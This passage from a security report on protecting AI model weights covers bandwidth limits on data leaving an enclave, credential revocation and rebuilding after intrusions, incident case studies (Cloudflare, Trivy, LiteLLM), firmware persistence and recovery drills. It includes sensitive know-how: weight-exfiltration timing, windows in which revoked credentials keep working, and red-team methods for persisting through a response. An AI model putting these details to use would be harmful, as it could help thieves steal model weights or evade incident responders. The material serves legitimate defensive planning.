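The ban on interactive coding would affect researchers most. Someone studying a model may try ten small changes in an afternoon, each prompted by the last result. If testing and signing take a day per change, the same work takes two weeks. The company can reduce this delay by letting researchers develop their methods on less capable models outside the enclave, or by approving a program once and letting them vary its settings.

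Some legitimate results are larger than the model. Interpretability researchers often record a model's internal values as it processes text. With 100 layers and 10,000 values per layer at two bytes each, one token produces 2 megabytes, and a million tokens produce 2 terabytes. Moving 2 terabytes out of the enclave at 1 megabit per second would take half a year, so the researchers would have to analyse the data inside and take out only a summary.

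Training across several sites is harder still. In ordinary distributed training, the sites exchange updates with one value for each parameter, often every few seconds. For a terabyte model, one uncompressed exchange could take 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that couriers could instead carry updates between sites once a day on encrypted media. A company would have to redesign its training method to work with so few exchanges.

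The tightest workable limit also depends on how many people use the model. At ten pages a day each, 1,000 employees need about 2.8 kilobits per second. At that rate, a thief would need more than six years to send a one-terabyte model, even after compressing it 13.9-fold. A public service with 100 million such users needs about 278 megabits per second, which is enough to send the same compressed model in 35 minutes.

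The intended use of an SL5 enclave lies between these cases, because a company that automates its research may run many copies of a model. If 100,000 agents each write ten pages an hour around the clock, they need 6.7 megabits per second, which is enough bandwidth that the compressed weights could be copied out in a day. Thiergart and colleagues therefore propose removing the models' reasoning text before answers leave the enclave, or sending out only a high-level plan for less capable models outside to carry out.

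## Revoking access and rebuilding after a compromise

A limit on outgoing data may give a company days to notice an intruder before they finish copying a whole model. The company then has to revoke all of the intruder's access, since one overlooked credential can let them back in. It also has to decide which machines and checkpoints it can still trust.

### The order of work

Once a security team knows that an attacker controls a host, it should work in roughly this order.

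1. Isolate the host. Cut its network connections but leave it switched on, because turning it off erases the memory.
2. Preserve evidence. Copy the memory and disk, and save the logs of other systems where the host cannot reach them.
3. End its sessions. Disable the accounts used on the host, then end their sessions at the login service and in each application.
4. Find and remove whatever the intruder added from it, such as SSH keys, API keys, login devices and new accounts.
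5. Replace every secret the host could read, using a clean machine.
6. Rebuild the host from a known-good image, meaning one that predates the intrusion and matches a digest stored elsewhere.
7. Enrol the rebuilt machine as if it were new, with new keys, and cancel its old identity.

Different people can do some of these steps at the same time. For example, copying a large disk takes hours, and the team should close open sessions while the copy runs.

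Some investigators prefer to watch an intruder quietly before revoking access, so that they can find every foothold and close them all at once. Isolating one machine may alert the intruder, who could then hide on the others. But this approach is poorly suited to a host with a route to model weights, because the intruder may need only minutes to copy a model.

Replacing secrets before revoking the credentials that can read them is the most damaging mistake. Suppose an intruder has copied a token that can read a store of 50 secrets. The team replaces the secrets between Monday and Wednesday and revokes the token on Wednesday evening. If the intruder reads the store on Wednesday afternoon, they get nearly all the new secrets. If the team had revoked the token first, the intruder would have got none of them. The team therefore has to start by revoking credentials that can read or issue other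 credentials, even though programs that depend on them will stop working until they receive new ones.

Doing other steps out of order also causes problems. If the team wipes a laptop before copying it, nobody can work out which secrets the malware read, so the company has to replace every secret it could have read. METR copied its researcher's laptop before wiping it. If the team rebuilds a server before removing the intruder's SSH key from a shared home directory, the rebuilt server will accept that key. If a rebuilt machine is given its old private key, any stolen copy of that key will still work.

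An organisation can deliberately delay revocation, as OpenAI did with its macOS signing certificate. OpenAI also checked everything already notarised under its old certificates for signs of misuse.

### Four credentials at Cloudflare

In October 2023, attackers who had broken into the login provider Okta obtained credentials belonging to its customer Cloudflare, which runs a network that delivers and protects websites. *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* (Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) credits a prompt response with containing the attack.

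Cloudflare meant to replace all the leaked credentials, which numbered in the thousands, but missed four because staff mistakenly believed nobody used them, according to Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*.

| Credential | What it opened |
|---|---|
| Token for Moveworks, an outside service | Remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian systems, which included its wiki and bug database |
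| Service account for Smartsheet, another outside service | Administrator rights in the bug database |
| Service account for Bitbucket | The source code system |
| Account in Amazon's cloud | A separate environment for Cloudflare's app marketplace, with no customer data and no route to the global network |

A company can delete an unused credential without interrupting anyone, so the belief that these were unused was a good reason to revoke them.

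The attacker began trying the credentials on 14 November, 27 days after the Okta breach. By the next day, they had used the Moveworks token and the Smartsheet account to get into the wiki and the bug database. On 16 November the attacker created a normal-looking user account, which would have kept working if Cloudflare had removed the Smartsheet account. On 22 November they installed Sliver, a remote-control program, on the Atlassian server. They also downloaded 76 of Cloudflare's 11,904 code repositories to that server. Cloudflare could not tell whether the code had left the company and assumed that it had.

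The attacker read bug reports about replacing secrets and about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. A company should therefore keep its recovery plans and incident notes on a system that a compromised employee account cannot access.

On 23 November at 15:58 UTC, the attacker added the Smartsheet account to an administrator group, triggering an automatic alert two minutes later. Cloudflare disabled that account at 16:35 and the attacker's own user account at 17:23. But the attacker's last known activity was at 10:44 the next morning, more than 18 hours after Cloudflare disabled the first account. Sliver probably kept the attacker connected, since it did not need either account, and Cloudflare did not remove it until 11:59.

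Cloudflare then replaced more than 5,000 production credentials, examined 4,893 systems for traces of the attacker, and reinstalled and restarted every machine in its global network. This work occupied much of its technical staff from 27 November to 5 January. The security company CrowdStrike did its own assessment and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed. Cloudflare's access rules, firewalls and hardware security keys had greatly limited the harm from the four credentials by confining the attacker to the Atlassian systems and the isolated Amazon environment.

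### An incomplete rotation at Trivy

Trivy is an open-source program from Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws. Many companies run it in their build systems, where it can often read the secrets used to publish software. In late February 2026, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated builds and stole a privileged token. On 1 March, Trivy's maintainers disclosed the incident and replaced their credentials.

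The maintainers' GitHub advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), says this replacement "was not atomic", because the maintainers did not revoke all the credentials at once. It took a few days, during which the attacker could have used a still-valid token to read the new secrets. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes the replacement as "not fully comprehensive" and attributes the attacker's remaining access to credentials that were still valid. Microsoft (2026) also traced the later attack to an earlier incident that Trivy had not fully cleaned up.

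The maintainers confirm that the rotation was staggered, and Aqua confirms that it was incomplete. Neither has identified the credential that let the attacker back in. The maintainers say the attacker may have stolen newly issued secrets, but they do not claim to have evidence of this.

On 19 March the attacker published a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on an add-on that runs Trivy inside GitHub builds, so builds using those labels ran malicious code. The code collected secrets and then ran the normal scan, so users saw the output they expected. The malicious Trivy version was available for about three hours and the altered add-on for about 12.

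Aqua's cleanup did not end the intrusion. On 22 March the attacker published two more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. Aqua concluded that the attacker had regained access after the initial containment.

#### From Trivy to AI companies

LiteLLM is an open-source program that connects applications to AI models from many providers, so the machines that run it often hold API keys for those models. On 24 March someone published two malicious versions that stayed available for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives Trivy as the believed source. In Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, the company's founders list three causes:

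- Every step of its build system shared one environment.
- Long-lived publishing credentials were stored in that environment.
- The build downloaded whatever version of Trivy was current, without fixing one in advance.

The malicious LiteLLM versions also collected credentials. Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). An extortion group claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. According to unconfirmed reports, this included customers' datasets and details of their AI projects.

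Meta paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated without pausing its projects, according to *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026). By July, Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). None of these accounts mentions stolen model weights. The AI companies more likely lost the secrecy of their training methods, which they could not restore by replacing a key.

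The European Commission was another victim. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, has high confidence that the attacker got in through Trivy. On 19 March the attacker stole a key to the Commission's Amazon cloud and used it to attach a new access key to an existing user. Replacing only the stolen key would have left the new one working. The Commission received its first alerts on 24 March and disabled both kinds of key the next day, but the attacker had already taken about 92 gigabytes of compressed data.

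#### A deleted file with a working key

After the March attack, LiteLLM replaced its own credentials and any related ones. In May it mistakenly published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff noticed and removed the file but did not revoke the key, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*.

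In October an attacker used the key to get into the tool. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack from there through three stolen GitHub tokens to a malicious release on 21 October. Martin cites an estimate by the security company Wiz that users downloaded the release about 49,000 times in roughly two hours. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon credentials, so a victim that took a working day to replace its secrets would probably have been too late.

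### Why revocation takes time

An administrator may click "revoke" and see a confirmation while the old credential still works elsewhere. There are four common reasons.

| Cause | How long access can continue | How to shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained token | Until it expires: an hour for a default SPIRE certificate, up to 36 hours for some temporary Amazon credentials | Withdraw the account's permissions, or change the key that signs the tokens |
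| Cached decision | As long as the service stores its last answer, often minutes | Clear the cache during an incident |
| Propagation between systems | Up to 15 minutes for account events in Microsoft Entra, and up to a day for changes to groups or policies | Disable the account instead of removing it from a group |
| Offline device | Until it reconnects and updates | Block it from the network until it has updated |

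A self-contained token includes the user's permissions and an expiry date, signed by the login service. An application can check the signature without contacting the login service, so it may keep accepting a token after someone has revoked it. Changing the signing key invalidates every token at once, but it also logs out all legitimate users. In Amazon's cloud, temporary credentials can keep working after the long-term key used to obtain them is disabled. But Amazon checks the account's permissions at each request, so removing those permissions stops the temporary credentials too. The Commission both disabled the compromised account's keys and removed its permissions.

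These delays can add up. Suppose a team disables an account at 09:07, the message takes 15 minutes to reach a storage gateway, and the gateway reuses each access decision for five minutes. The gateway may then accept the account's requests until 09:27. If it also accepts self-contained tokens without checking for revocation, a 12-hour token issued at 08:55 will work until 20:55.

Offline machines are easy to forget because they cause no trouble during the incident. A server that was switched off when the company deleted an SSH key may still accept that key when it restarts a month later.

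### Persistence below the operating system

Reinstalling the operating system replaces the contents of the disk but leaves the motherboard's firmware, which is stored on a separate chip. Most servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small computer that lets administrators restart and repair the server remotely. It has its own software and usually its own network connection, and it runs even when the rest of the server is off. An intruder who has altered the firmware or the controller's software may be able to reinfect a rebuilt server.

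Updating the firmware may not help if the compromised controller performs the update. iLOBleed, malware disclosed in 2021 that targets the management controllers of HPE servers, blocked updates while reporting that they had succeeded. The team therefore needs a separate security chip to measure the firmware, or has to read and rewrite the memory chip with an external device.

How far to go depends on what the intruder could do:

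- If the intruder had only an ordinary user's rights, and there is no sign that they gained more, rebuilding the disk is usually enough.
- If the intruder had administrator rights, the team should also verify or rewrite the firmware of the motherboard and controller, and change the controller's passwords.
- If the team can't verify the firmware independently, or a state-backed intruder controlled a machine that handles protected weights, the company should replace the affected hardware.

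Replacing a laptop is cheap compared with investigating its firmware. A server with eight accelerators may cost several hundred thousand dollars, so a company will want to replace only the motherboard and controller if it can. But accelerators and network cards also have firmware, which the team has to check before reusing them. The team can also move a suspect server to work that involves no protected weights or credentials.

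An attacker tried and failed to reach a management server at Cloudflare's data centre in São Paulo. Cloudflare returned the data centre's equipment to the manufacturers, whose specialists found nothing, but still replaced the equipment as a precaution. The data centre was not yet in production, so this decision was much easier than it would be for a cluster in the middle of a training run.

### Choosing a checkpoint to trust

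Rebuilding the nodes does not repair a model that an intruder may have altered. The company also has to find a checkpoint saved before the intrusion began, not just before it was detected. In Cloudflare's case, the attacker had been active for nine days before the alert.

1. Find the earliest sign of the intruder on any system that could change the training job, its data or its code.
2. Subtract a safety margin, because the intruder may have arrived before leaving a trace. The margin should be longer if old logs are missing.
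3. Take the last checkpoint saved before that date. Check its digest against the signed record, and make sure that the intruder could not have used the signing service.
4. Check the data and code for the rest of the run. Restarting from a clean checkpoint with poisoned data would produce the same damage again.

Suppose a job uses 8,000 accelerators. The company detects an intruder on day 60, finds the earliest sign on day 50 and chooses a margin of five days. It therefore returns to the checkpoint from day 45 and discards

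8,000 × 24 × 15 = 2.88 million accelerator-hours

At an assumed $2 an hour, this costs $5.76 million, including $1.92 million for the safety margin. The model will also be at least 15 days late.

If *p* is the chance that the intruder tampered with the later checkpoints and *L* is the loss from using a corrupted model, discarding the work makes financial sense when

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *C* is the cost of repeating it. With *C* at $5.76 million and *L* at $500 million, the company should discard the work if the chance of tampering is above about 1.2%. Nobody can estimate *p* that precisely, but the calculation shows that fairly weak suspicion can justify the expense for an important model. A small research model may not be worth repeating.

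The company can limit its losses by restarting from the old checkpoint on clean nodes while investigators examine the newer checkpoints. If the lineage records show that the hostile node took no part in the job, and investigators find no other way the attacker could have reached it, the company can return to the newest checkpoint and lose only the computing time spent on the restarted run.

All of this requires the old checkpoint to still exist. Companies often delete checkpoints to save space, and a company that keeps only the last week's would have none from before a nine-day intrusion. Keeping each day's checkpoint for 90 days, in storage that training nodes cannot delete from, would cover most of the intrusions described here.

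### A drill for one laptop

A drill can measure how long recovery takes before a real attack happens. In this invented example, testers work with the security team's managers but do not warn the staff who will respond. The testers hold copies of a researcher's session cookie, one of her API keys and her SSH key. Every minute, they use each of the three to send a harmless request from another machine. They have also added an SSH key under her name on a login gateway and left an unrecorded API key in a notes file on her laptop.

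| Time | Action | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | An alert reports that an unfamiliar program has read the browser's cookies | On-call analyst |
| 09:05 | Cut the laptop's network access and leave it switched on | On-call analyst |
| 09:07 | Disable the researcher's account, end her sessions and block new enrolments in her name | Identity team |
| 09:10 | Call her on a number already on file and ask her to stop using the laptop | Incident lead |
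| 09:15 | Start copying the laptop's memory and disk, and save logs from other systems | Forensic specialist |
| 09:30 | List the keys and devices added to her accounts in the past 90 days, and ask her about each | Identity team |
| 10:00 | Start replacing the 20 secrets that the access inventory lists for the laptop, beginning with those that open others | Owner of each secret |
| 13:00 | Give her a new laptop and enrol it in person | IT support |
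| 16:00 | Test whether the old credentials still work and report what remains | Incident lead |

The most useful measure is the time from detection to the last request that any system accepts. Suppose the company detects the compromise at 09:00, and the cookie stops working at 09:08, the API key at 10:40 and the SSH key at 11:25. The measured time is two hours and 25 minutes, because an attacker would use whichever credential lasted longest. The API key kept working because disabling an account does not disable its API keys. The SSH key kept working on one server that was restarting when the company removed the key from all the others.

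Calculating the share of secrets replaced requires knowing how many there were. By 16:00 the staff have replaced 19 of the 20 secrets in the inventory, or 95%. They do not know about the API key in the notes file, so the true figure is 19 of 21, or about 90%. Even a very high share can be too low. Cloudflare had replaced at least 99.8% of its leaked credentials, if the "thousands" it reported were at least 2,000. The team should report each remaining secret by name, along with what it gives access to.

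The team should end up with no unexplained enrolments. In this case, the researcher does not recognise the SSH key on the gateway. Whoever added it may have used the gateway to collect other people's credentials, so deleting the key is not enough. The gateway is now a second suspect host, and the team has to start again at step 1.

Fast revocation helps most when the attacker still needs several steps to get from the compromised laptop to the weights. It would not prevent a quick theft by someone with direct access to them.

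### Testing the recovery

A red team, a group that the company authorises to attack it, often stops once it has reached its target. To test recovery, it should stay and try to survive the response. With safeguards and written permission, it could try to:

- use a planted credential to read new secrets while staff are replacing the old ones;
- return with a key, account or device that it added before detection;
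- use an old token on a less important system that may not check for revocation;
- persuade the help desk to enrol another laptop in the researcher's name;
- find out whether restoring a backup brings back a deleted key;
- leave a harmless change in a spare server's firmware and see whether the rebuild detects it;
- offer a training job an old or altered checkpoint.

An outside assessor should ask for the original records of such a test as well as the company's summary. For each credential, the records should show when someone revoked it, when a system last accepted it and when a system first refused it. The assessor should also see the list of credentials the company decided not to replace, with the evidence for each decision. Cloudflare would have needed logs showing that the four credentials had not been used recently, and someone checking the logs might have found that they were active.

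For rebuilt machines, the assessor needs the digest of the image, the firmware measurements and the new enrolment record. For software, one example is LiteLLM, which after the March attack compared its releases from version 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the source code they were supposed to come from, and published the releases' digests so that users could check their own copies. For a training run, the assessor should ask how the company dated the intrusion and why it trusts the checkpoint it chose.

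The assessor should choose the laptop and the time of the drill. If the company chooses, it may pick a well-documented machine on a quiet weekday, when everyone who knows how to replace the secrets on it is at work. A real alert can come on a holiday, as Cloudflare's did on Thanksgiving afternoon.
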